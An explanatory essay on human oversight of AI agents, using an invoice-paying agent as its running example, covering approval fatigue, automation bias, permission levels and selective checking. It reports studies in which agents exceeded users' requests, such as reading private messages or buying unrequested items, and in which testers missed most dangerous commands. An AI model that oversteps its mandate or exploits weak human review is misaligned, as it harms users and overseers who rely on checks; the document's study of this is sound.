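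Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. The organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The law doesn't generally require these people to approve every output. Article 14 does require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, and with some exceptions.

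The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include routine bookkeeping. A manager who says the Act obliges her to approve each invoice is most likely mistaken, though her firm's own financial controls may well require it. If the same firm uses AI to rank job applicants, the manager in charge of hiring has a much better case. Even then, the Act places the duty of oversight on the organisation and fines the organisation for breaking it. The hiring manager becomes personally answerable because her employer assigns the oversight to her.

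Ordinary law already makes companies answer for what their AI systems tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website said this wasn't allowed, and the airline refused him the discount. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had negligently misinformed Moffatt, and ordered it to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

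Air Canada's argument was much like the one about Kevin, and it failed, though a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information. A firm that can't pass responsibility to its software has good reason to make an employee responsible for watching the software. The ruling doesn't cover which employee should answer for a mistake inside the firm, or whether that person could have prevented it.

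### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks the person chosen to answer for an automated system's failure is often the wrong one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over an automated system can likewise absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude and stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish thinks the automation that had left the pilots unprepared got too little attention.

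Suppose a finance manager has two hours to approve a thousand payments. That gives her about seven seconds for each, too little time to compare the bank details with the supplier's file. If a forged invoice gets through, the approval log will show her name. On this view, her approval gives the firm someone to blame but does little to protect its money.

One reply is that she could have refused to sign, asked for more time or read only the largest payments, so she had some control over how she checked, even if she had little over the forged invoice. This reply is fair if she really had those options, but not if the firm would have punished her for holding up the batch, or if nobody had told her that the agent accepts new bank details by email.

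A fatal crash in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. US crash investigators named the driver's inattention as the main cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation tends to produce. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

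Vasquez had some control, since an attentive driver could have braked. But Uber had given her a job that consisted mostly of watching a car drive itself. Vasquez and Uber could therefore both deserve blame, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The case supports Elish's concern about who is held responsible for a failure, but not the stronger claim that people in this position have no control.

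Wiles's results are compatible with Elish's account because the two concern different people's judgments. Some managers in Wiles's experiment shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI, while Elish describes whom everyone else blames afterwards. A manager might check ALEX-3's budget less carefully because she sees it as ALEX-3's work, and the director might still hold her responsible for it.

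The EU's requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority partly addresses this problem by giving a hiring manager grounds to object if she can't stop the system. She is also entitled to "support", but it is less clear whether that includes enough time. For an invoice agent, the firm has to settle these questions itself. When a wrong payment goes out, the director can start by asking whether the manager had the information, time and permission to stop it. If she didn't, he should talk to whoever assigned her a thousand payments to check in two hours.

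## Why checking often misses the error

Suppose the director responds by giving the manager two working days instead of two hours to check her thousand payments. She has about a minute for each one and the authority to stop any of them, but she may still approve the forged invoice. Doubt about the agent or fear of blame can explain why she checks the batch, but neither helps her find the errors in it.

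### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed factory control rooms and cockpits where automatic systems did the work and people watched for faults. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep up their visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that nobody can reliably watch for rare faults, and that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

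The half-hour limit comes from watching a dial, so it may not apply exactly to checking invoices. But suppose that two of the thousand payments are wrong and the manager reads one a minute. Her first half hour covers 30 payments, which have only about a 6% chance of including either error. She will probably reach both errors after hours of reading correct payments. If 50 payments were wrong, she would find one every 20 minutes on average, which would give her a reason to keep looking. So when an agent makes fewer errors, each one is harder to notice.

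Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is working. This is less of a problem with invoices, since the manager can compare a price with an order as well as the agent can. It becomes a problem if she stops matching invoices herself, because she may gradually forget which suppliers always round up and which never bill in advance. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that these ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

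A manager can become complacent when an AI tool has a good record. If she finds three errors in the first month, one in the second and none in the third, each clean batch gives her a reason to read the next one less closely.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person adopts a wrong output. For example, the agent reports that two missing boxes were a short delivery, and the manager agrees, although the warehouse has noted that a second parcel is on its way. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the agent marks 40 of 1,000 invoices as doubtful and the manager reads only those, she will miss a forgery among the rest.

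Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when someone has to approve many actions in a row. It can affect even a manager who distrusts the agent. She may click "approve" for the two-hundredth time without reading, because the previous 199 requests looked the same and she approved them all. Reminding her of the agent's mistakes might make her less complacent, but it wouldn't reduce the number of requests she has to review.

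### One dangerous command among routine requests

The largest recent test of this kind of approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking users on several of its plans to approve each action by default and let an automated check review the actions instead. To compare the two, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one of the requests for approval contained a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous would have run, because only the text of the request was different.)

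The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers rejected about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

Approval fatigue would explain the fall from 17% to 5%, though testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that nothing in a test could do much harm.

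Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two caught, from which the rest follows:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' checks to the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. A firm that adds a human check to an automated one may therefore catch fewer extra errors than it would expect from the human's overall catch rate, because the two checks may miss the same errors.

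There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to a finance office. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and its customers wanted fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. A manager responsible for the money has more reason to check carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command, including the harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

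Anthropic reports that among real work sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which kind of check to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is compatible with its results, because examining a single major change in a day, knowing that it is major, is very different from answering the fifty-first routine request.

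People did much better in a smaller study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 60% of these excessive actions and approved the rest. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, because a traveller might want a lounge pass she hadn't asked for. The descriptions were in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions exceeded the request, so attention was less likely to fade.

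Participants in another of Yan's groups first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about the actions that went too far, they approved 67% of them. Yan warns that this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 40%, because the rules determined which actions people saw. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, even in this one, which blocked the least. A manager's feeling of being in control is therefore weak evidence that her checks are working.

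### Why people reject more plans than actions

Anthropic found that, in real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. (Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% for single actions.) The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests probably were harmless. The evidence that people miss dangerous requests comes from the testers.

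A plan is easier to judge than finished work because the manager sees it while she is still thinking about what she wants, and can compare it with her intentions. If the agent plans to pay any invoice within 5% of the order, she knows at once that she wanted 2%. Payment 612 looks like payment 611, and she has to open two other documents to find out whether it is right. Her decision about the plan also affects the whole batch, so it deserves several minutes of her time, and rejecting the plan wastes no finished work.

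But a rejection doesn't mean she has found an error. She may prefer a different approach, or have thought of something else she wants. People can also reject plenty of plans and still accept the bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent, built on an older model, for six everyday tasks such as credit card payments and travel bookings. The agent's plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. The study scored how well people's trust matched each plan's quality, from 0 to 1. The groups' averages were between 0.75 and 0.97 for the sound plans, but between 0.03 and 0.27 for the flawed ones. Most people seem to have trusted nearly every plan, since the flawed plans also looked plausible.

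Participants who could edit the plans improved the worst one slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but lowered the scores of the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. A reviewer who feels obliged to change something can therefore make a good plan worse.

A good plan also doesn't guarantee good work. In one task the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. It got the task right about 5% of the time when it worked alone and a little over 20% of the time when people could step in during the work, so most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

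### Reviewing a wrong answer

When AI gives advice, a person has to judge an answer rather than an action. Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, some of the 359 participants could consult an AI assistant. It answered some puzzles correctly and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to others. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice about 80% of the time.

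Participants without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was right but only 32% when it was wrong. Having the assistant also raised their confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". The puzzles were designed to mislead, which is true of forged invoices but not of most invoices.

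Experienced reviewers miss fewer of an AI's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Their accuracy on the other cases shows that the radiologists could read the images, but many gave up a correct reading or never formed one.

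*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring trial result. Pathologists made 5,264 assessments with the help of an AI, and only 12 of these, or 0.2%, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The rate was low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong, and less because the pathologists were vigilant. The AI erred in 120 cases, and the pathologists adopted its error with harmful results in about one in ten of them, which is still far better than the radiologists did.

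Time pressure doesn't always make people more likely to follow wrong AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. In about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing the AI's. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Shaw and Nave found that people followed wrong advice 72% of the time with a 30-second limit and 75% without one, although the limit made them much worse at solving the puzzles by themselves. So giving the manager more time may help her work out the right answer, but it won't necessarily make her question the agent's answer.

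Confidence in the AI is a more consistent warning sign. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. The experts in Rosbach's study relied on the AI more when they felt confident while using it. They relied on it less if they were more experienced or had been confident in their own estimates beforehand.

Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with AI. When the AI's answer carried a citation that appeared to support it, physicians accepted correct advice more often (77%, up from 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, down from 92%). An invoice agent that attaches a purchase order to every payment could have the same effect on a manager who sees the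 document but doesn't compare the figures.

Software developers face a similar difficulty with code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51% said it was hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Care in reviewing code also didn't carry over to approving the agent's actions, such as running a command. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

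Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The developers reported their own behavior, so the true figures may well be higher.

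### When a check finds errors and when it only reassures

A check works best when the checker can compare the agent's answer with something that didn't come from the agent. The manager can do this with the supplier's original file, but not with the agent's summary of it. She can also compare the answer with a judgment she made before seeing it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites studies in which people over-relied on AI less often if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, but those who did tended to have seen its suggestions early.

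The effort needed to check and correct an AI's work also matters. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that an AI's explanations reduce overreliance if checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Comparing two bank account numbers is easy, but deciding whether a consultant's fee was reasonable may take as long as the original negotiation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work. If the manager can approve a payment with one click but has to fill in a form to stop it, she will probably stop fewer payments.

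People also need to learn what they missed. Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the money and how much from the feedback, and even this group followed wrong advice more than half the time. A finance manager gets much less feedback. An underpaid supplier may complain after a month, and an overpaid one may say nothing, so she thinks she was right in many cases where she was wrong.

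Without feedback, a manager can feel reassured by a check that found few of the errors. For the manager who corrected 12 of 6,000 payments, the agent's error rate is 0.2% only if she missed nothing. If she caught 13.6% of the errors, as the testers did, there were about 88 errors, the rate was about 1.5%, and she approved about 76 wrong payments. Her records look the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, she could ask a colleague to check part of the same batch without seeing her corrections. If the colleague finds six errors and the manager had caught two of those, she is catching roughly a third of all errors, and probably less, because both people will tend to find the obvious ones.

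Her catch rate also changes which payments are worth checking. At an error rate of 1%, a $40 check pays for itself on payments above $5,000 if she catches 80% of errors, but only above about $29,400 if she catches 13.6%. A quick glance that takes $1 of her time and catches 13.6% of errors may still be worthwhile, since it pays for itself on any payment above about $735. But she and the director can't treat it as a full check. If he cancels the monthly audit because she "checks everything", the firm may lose more money than if she had never looked.

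## Human control over tools built to act alone

If a manager catches few errors by reading every payment, she might as well let the agent work alone, as its vendor intended. She can also keep control of it in ways that take less attention than reading. The control she can safely give up depends partly on what "alone" means, because people use "autonomy" for three different things.

### Ability, permission and supervision

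An invoice agent can be autonomous in three senses. It has the ability to act alone if it can read an invoice, match it to an order and pay it without help. It has permission to act alone if the firm lets it release payments, say those up to $10,000, without anyone's approval. It is unsupervised if nobody looks at what it does.

An agent's ability, its access and the supervision it receives often don't match. A very able agent may have no access to the bank, while a cheap tool that confuses suppliers with similar names may have full access because somebody set up its account carelessly. A rule may require the manager to approve every payment, but if she approves them without reading, the agent is unsupervised in practice. Or the firm may let the agent pay without approval while she follows its log all morning.

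Vendors who advertise an agent as autonomous usually mean that it is capable. Most tests of autonomy also measure ability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, but a benchmark score doesn't show how often an agent will involve its user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose how often an agent involves its user, whatever its ability. They define five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the work with it, and a consultant gives it feedback and direction. An approver deals only with the most consequential actions, and an observer can do little more than switch the agent off.

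Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from its power to act. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with access to many tools may ask for feedback at every step. A manager deciding how far to trust a new agent can therefore restrict its access to tools, require it to ask for feedback more often, or both.

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil rate each AI system on two scales, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. Ability sets an upper limit on permission but doesn't decide it, just as an employee may be able to sign a contract and still need approval. The five levels of permission have informal names: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". With "instructions on", the invoice agent would only recommend payments. With "eyes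 on", it would make them, but only with approval or if someone could reverse them or limit the damage. With "mind on", the manager would set goals and limits in advance instead of approving individual payments. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three levels.

### Automating some parts of a task more than others

A firm doesn't have to choose one level for a whole task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. For the invoice agent, a cautious manager might set them like this:

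| Function | The agent's work | Level she might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads invoices, orders and delivery records | Fully automatic |
| Analysing it | Matches them and calculates any difference | Fully automatic |
| Choosing an action | Decides whether to pay for 98 boxes or 100 | Automatic for small differences, otherwise it proposes and she decides |
| Carrying it out | Releases the money | Automatic up to $10,000, otherwise it waits for her |

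Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale for decisions and actions that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 research on undersea robots. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

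Levels 5 and 6 differ most when the manager is away. At level 5, payments need her approval, so suppliers wait until she returns. At level 6, payments go out at four o'clock unless she objects, even if nobody has checked them. A firm could sensibly use level 6 for a $50 invoice from an old supplier and level 5 for a supplier's new bank details.

Some critics object that such scales make every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. More automation doesn't always mean less control. If the bank refuses any payment above $10,000 without a human signature, the manager has firm control over large payments, and the agent can still handle the rest alone. She can set this limit once, in a few minutes, and it works even if she stops paying attention.

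### Does complete checking defeat the purpose?

Managers and vendors often argue about supervision as if the two sides had to be in conflict. The argument behind this goes roughly as follows:

1. The value of an agent lies in the human time it frees.
2. Checking every step uses up that time.
3. So checking every step defeats the purpose of having an agent.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but neither is true in general.

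Firms often buy an agent mainly to free staff time, and that may be the only reason that counts if the finance director approved the purchase to save two salaries. But an agent can also do better work or finish it sooner. If clerks get 3% of invoices wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, the firm gains from using the agent even if someone reads every payment. It also gains if the agent pays within ten days and earns a 2% supplier discount that the old three-week process missed.

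Whether checking uses up the time saved depends on how long a check takes compared with the work itself. Suppose a larger firm receives 200 invoices a day and a clerk needs five minutes to process each one by hand, or nearly 17 hours in total. If checking the agent's work takes three minutes an invoice, checking all of them takes ten hours. The firm still saves almost seven hours a day, though it may have hoped to save 17. It would save no time on a consultant's report that takes as long to verify as to write.

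The words "every step" also matter. An agent may take a dozen steps to process one invoice, and a manager who had to approve each of them would soon prefer to have clerks do the work. Checking only the finished payment is much quicker, and approving the matching rules covers the whole batch. The argument is right about step-by-step approval, but many people who say they want control over an agent don't want that kind of control.

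Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that higher autonomy requires less frequent and weaker oversight. This is true by definition if autonomy means the absence of supervision, but false if it means ability, since an agent can become better at matching invoices while its manager checks as much as before. Someone who argues that a tool "built to act alone" shouldn't need supervision assumes, without giving a reason, that a capable tool needs none.

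Tomašev and colleagues point out that on high-consequence tasks, rigorous monitoring of an AI agent may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. If checking the agent's work would cost at least as much as doing it, and an unchecked error would be unacceptable, the firm should give the task to a person.

### Two hundred invoices a day

At the firm with 200 invoices a day, checking them all takes ten hours, which is more than one person's working day. The firm could instead check every payment above $10,000 and a random sample of the rest. Suppose ten of the day's invoices are above the limit and average $40,000, while the other 190 average $300. Checking the ten large invoices and ten randomly chosen small ones before any money leaves would take an hour.

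Suppose also that the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong whatever their size, that an error loses the whole payment, and that a check catches 80% of errors. (Three minutes is a much quicker check than the $40 one in the earlier examples.) On an average day, the two methods compare like this:

| | Check all 200 | Check 10 large and 10 random small payments |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 hours | 1 hour |
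| Share of the money examined | 100% | 88% |
| Wrong payments caught, out of 2 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Loss prevented | $3,656 | $3,224 |
| Loss remaining | $914 | $1,346 |

The selective method prevents 88% of the losses that checking everything would, in a tenth of the time, even though it misses more than nine in ten errors. The other nine hours of checking would prevent another $432 of losses, or $48 an hour. A firm that pays an accountant $60 an hour would lose money on those hours, even if it never recovered a wrong payment.

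The table also assumes that the reviewer is as alert in the tenth hour as in the first. Reviewers' attention tends to fade, so this assumption favors the full check. If fatigue lowered the catch rate from 80% to below about 71%, checking every payment would prevent less loss than checking 20 payments well.

Nearly all the errors that slip through are small. There would be about 37 a month, costing the firm up to $11,000 if nobody returned the money. But more than half of the remaining loss comes from the rare large payment that somebody checked and wrongly approved. A second person could reread the ten large payments in half an hour. Catching 80% of the errors the first person missed would save another $640 a day. Two readers tend to miss the same errors, so the true saving is probably much lower, but even $160 a day would be worth far more per hour than reading the small payments.

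The day's random sample has only about a 5% chance of including any given small payment, so it will rarely catch a one-off mistake. It is much better at revealing a fault that affects many payments. If an update makes the agent misread a tenth of the small invoices, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the errors on the first day. The manager can then stop the agent and have someone check the whole batch.

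A dishonest supplier who knows about a fixed limit can also take advantage of it, by sending two invoices for $9,500 instead of one for $19,000, or by adding $20 to every small bill. The firm can make this harder by keeping the exact limit secret, adding up each supplier's invoices over a week, and checking every change of bank details, whatever the amount. None of these measures finds an invoice that the agent skipped. To find one, someone has to compare the list of payments with the invoices that arrived by post and email.

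### What people prefer

The general public seems to want partial automation. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people said how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers and "none" in 16%. They chose complete automation in 11.1% of answers about workplace tasks and 17.0% of answers about personal finance. Participants trusted a team of a human and an AI more than an AI agent alone, but hardly more than a human worker alone.

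Wheeler and colleagues call the middle ground "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of a task while a person stays involved or keeps the final decision. The written answers only partly support this. Nearly half (48.0%) asked the AI to carry out the task, and 66.2% asked it to help or work alongside them, with many asking for both. But only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or decide. One researcher coded these answers, and the question was how the AI should do the task, so people may have taken their own approval for granted. One participant wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and show proof that it had done so. A manager could likewise ask for a bank confirmation, which takes seconds to read.

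*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers imagined "Manager Clone Agents", which imitate a particular manager and act for her. One manager wanted to approve certain ranges of decisions in advance. Her agent would answer her team's questions within those ranges and alert her to anything outside them. Another manager proposed giving agents visible ranks, so that staff could ignore an agent's commands until it had reached "Gold level". A third wanted her agent to give reminders rather than make decisions. Two participants compared such levels to the automation levels of self-driving cars.

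The participants were writing stories about the future, so the workshops show which arrangements managers can imagine but not which they would use. The participants also had different reasons for wanting limits. Some worried that an agent would misrepresent them, while the manager who proposed the ranks wondered what the point of his job would be if an agent could do it. Better performance might persuade the first group to raise an agent's rank, but it probably wouldn't persuade him.

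Ranges of approved decisions would suit the invoice agent. It could settle price differences below 2% itself, refer those between 2% and 5% to a clerk, and send anything larger to the manager. She would then see few cases, most of which would need her judgment.

### What developers do

The best evidence on how people supervise agents still comes from software developers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in summer 2025. Most supervised mainly before and after the agent worked. Beforehand, they planned the work with the agent and set limits, such as a list of files it must never delete. Afterward, they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work, and when they did, they mostly glanced at the log.

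One reason may be that they had divided the work into small pieces, so there was little time to watch and each piece was easy to test. They also adjusted their reviews to the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. (Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were regular users of agents.)

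The developers in the study by Park and colleagues also did much of their supervising before and after an agent worked. While they waited for an agent, some supervised another one or watched YouTube. In the first 30 Reddit discussions they analysed, the researchers marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning and only 73 about monitoring. The count for monitoring may be low because people find it too dull to write about. Some developers also had another AI do part of the checking. One developer had a model from one company write a plan and a model from another company criticise it until the two agreed.

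Most developers want an agent to check in before it finishes. Of the 21 experienced software engineers surveyed in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), 11 wanted check-ins at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Hedwig* also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. Milestones are a good compromise for work with natural stages, because the person sees a finished piece and can still change what comes next.

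Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask a developer about a change. If she keeps approving a certain kind of change, it stops asking about it, and if she rejects some, it asks more often. In a test with an invented cautious user, Hedwig asked about all four changes that needed her attention and two that didn't. Anthropic's Claude Code, given the user's preferences as written rules, asked about only two of the four. With an invented easygoing user, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. The test covered just 11 file changes, and another AI model decided which questions were necessary.

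A system that learns from approvals when to stop asking is risky if people approve without reading. If a tired manager approved 50 payments in a row, the system would learn to stop asking about similar payments, when perhaps it should have suggested a break. Learning from approvals would be safer if the system also counted errors found later in audits.

### How many agents one person can supervise

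Managers have long had to consider their span of control, the number of people one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI and ask how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They give no number, and research on human organisations suggests that there isn't a single one, because the span depends on the field and on how much an error matters.

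The time each review takes limits how many agents one person can supervise. If an agent works for 30 minutes and then waits five minutes while someone reviews its work, one person reviewing without a pause can keep at most seven such agents busy. If each review takes 15 minutes, the limit falls to three. At the firm with 200 invoices a day, the selective checks take an hour, so one employee could in theory supervise eight agents of that kind in an eight-hour day. In practice the number would be lower, because agents finish at the same time, problems take longer than routine reviews, and nobody can check payments carefully for eight hours.

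*OrchVis* (2025) cites research showing that the effort of directing agents one by one grows at least in proportion to their number. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies from control rooms and robotics in which people supervised less well when they had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. People who only monitor also notice failures later and need time to work out what has happened before they can step in.

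Experience managing people may help users supervise AI agents. Six participants in the studies for *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for running several coding agents at once, compared the work to managing staff. They matched agents to tasks by their "background", such as the files an agent had to work from, much as they would assign research assistants. The researchers suggest teaching people how to set checkpoints and divide their attention, which a finance manager may already know how to do better than a programmer who has never managed a team.

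Another remedy is to have one agent supervise the others and summarise their work for a person, as OrchVis does. The person has less to read but depends on the summary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that a monitoring agent is open to the same risks as the agents it monitors, and that finding a problem doesn't prevent it. The first objection is weaker if the monitor is a different kind of program. A simple script that compares account numbers can't misread an email the way a language model can.

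*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review. This can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong, because people keep approving the work. A manager whose team approves payments can test for it by having a colleague add ten deliberately wrong payments to a month's batches, with a block at the bank so that none can go out. If the team stops only two, it has too much to review, whatever its members say about their workload.

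### Why longer tasks are harder to inspect

An agent that can work longer needs fewer instructions, so one person can start more agents. But each result is larger and harder to judge. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found agents' code harder to understand than their own. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After each correction, the developers felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts too.

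Suppose the agent reconciles a year of supplier accounts. If it misreads a credit note in February, the error carries through to the December balance, and nobody can see the cause from the balance itself. If the manager compares the agent's figures with suppliers' own statements at the end of every month, she finds the error in February. Twelve comparisons at ten minutes each take two hours, far less than the 27 hours a skilled person might need for the whole job, and they can prevent ten months of work based on a wrong figure.

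This works because the suppliers' statements don't come from the agent, but many long tasks have no such independent source to check against. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research by Zhu and colleagues, who found that human oversight is hardest to scale when a task is easy to do and hard to verify. An agent could write 50 assessments of suppliers' financial health in an hour, and an analyst might need a day to verify one. A firm that can't verify such work has to break it into parts it can verify, or treat the result as advice.

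### Should permission catch up with ability?

Some evidence supports the view that firms hold capable agents back. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. At the firm with 200 invoices a day, someone cautious enough to insist on reading everything spends nine extra hours to prevent $432 of losses.

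But a company can have good reason to give a tool less autonomy than it is capable of. Zheng and colleagues describe two ExxonMobil systems that are deliberately kept one level below what they can do. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the repairs alone, but a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data, so a person approves the important ones. The other only advises engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and if a crew installs equipment of the wrong size down a well, nobody can undo the mistake.

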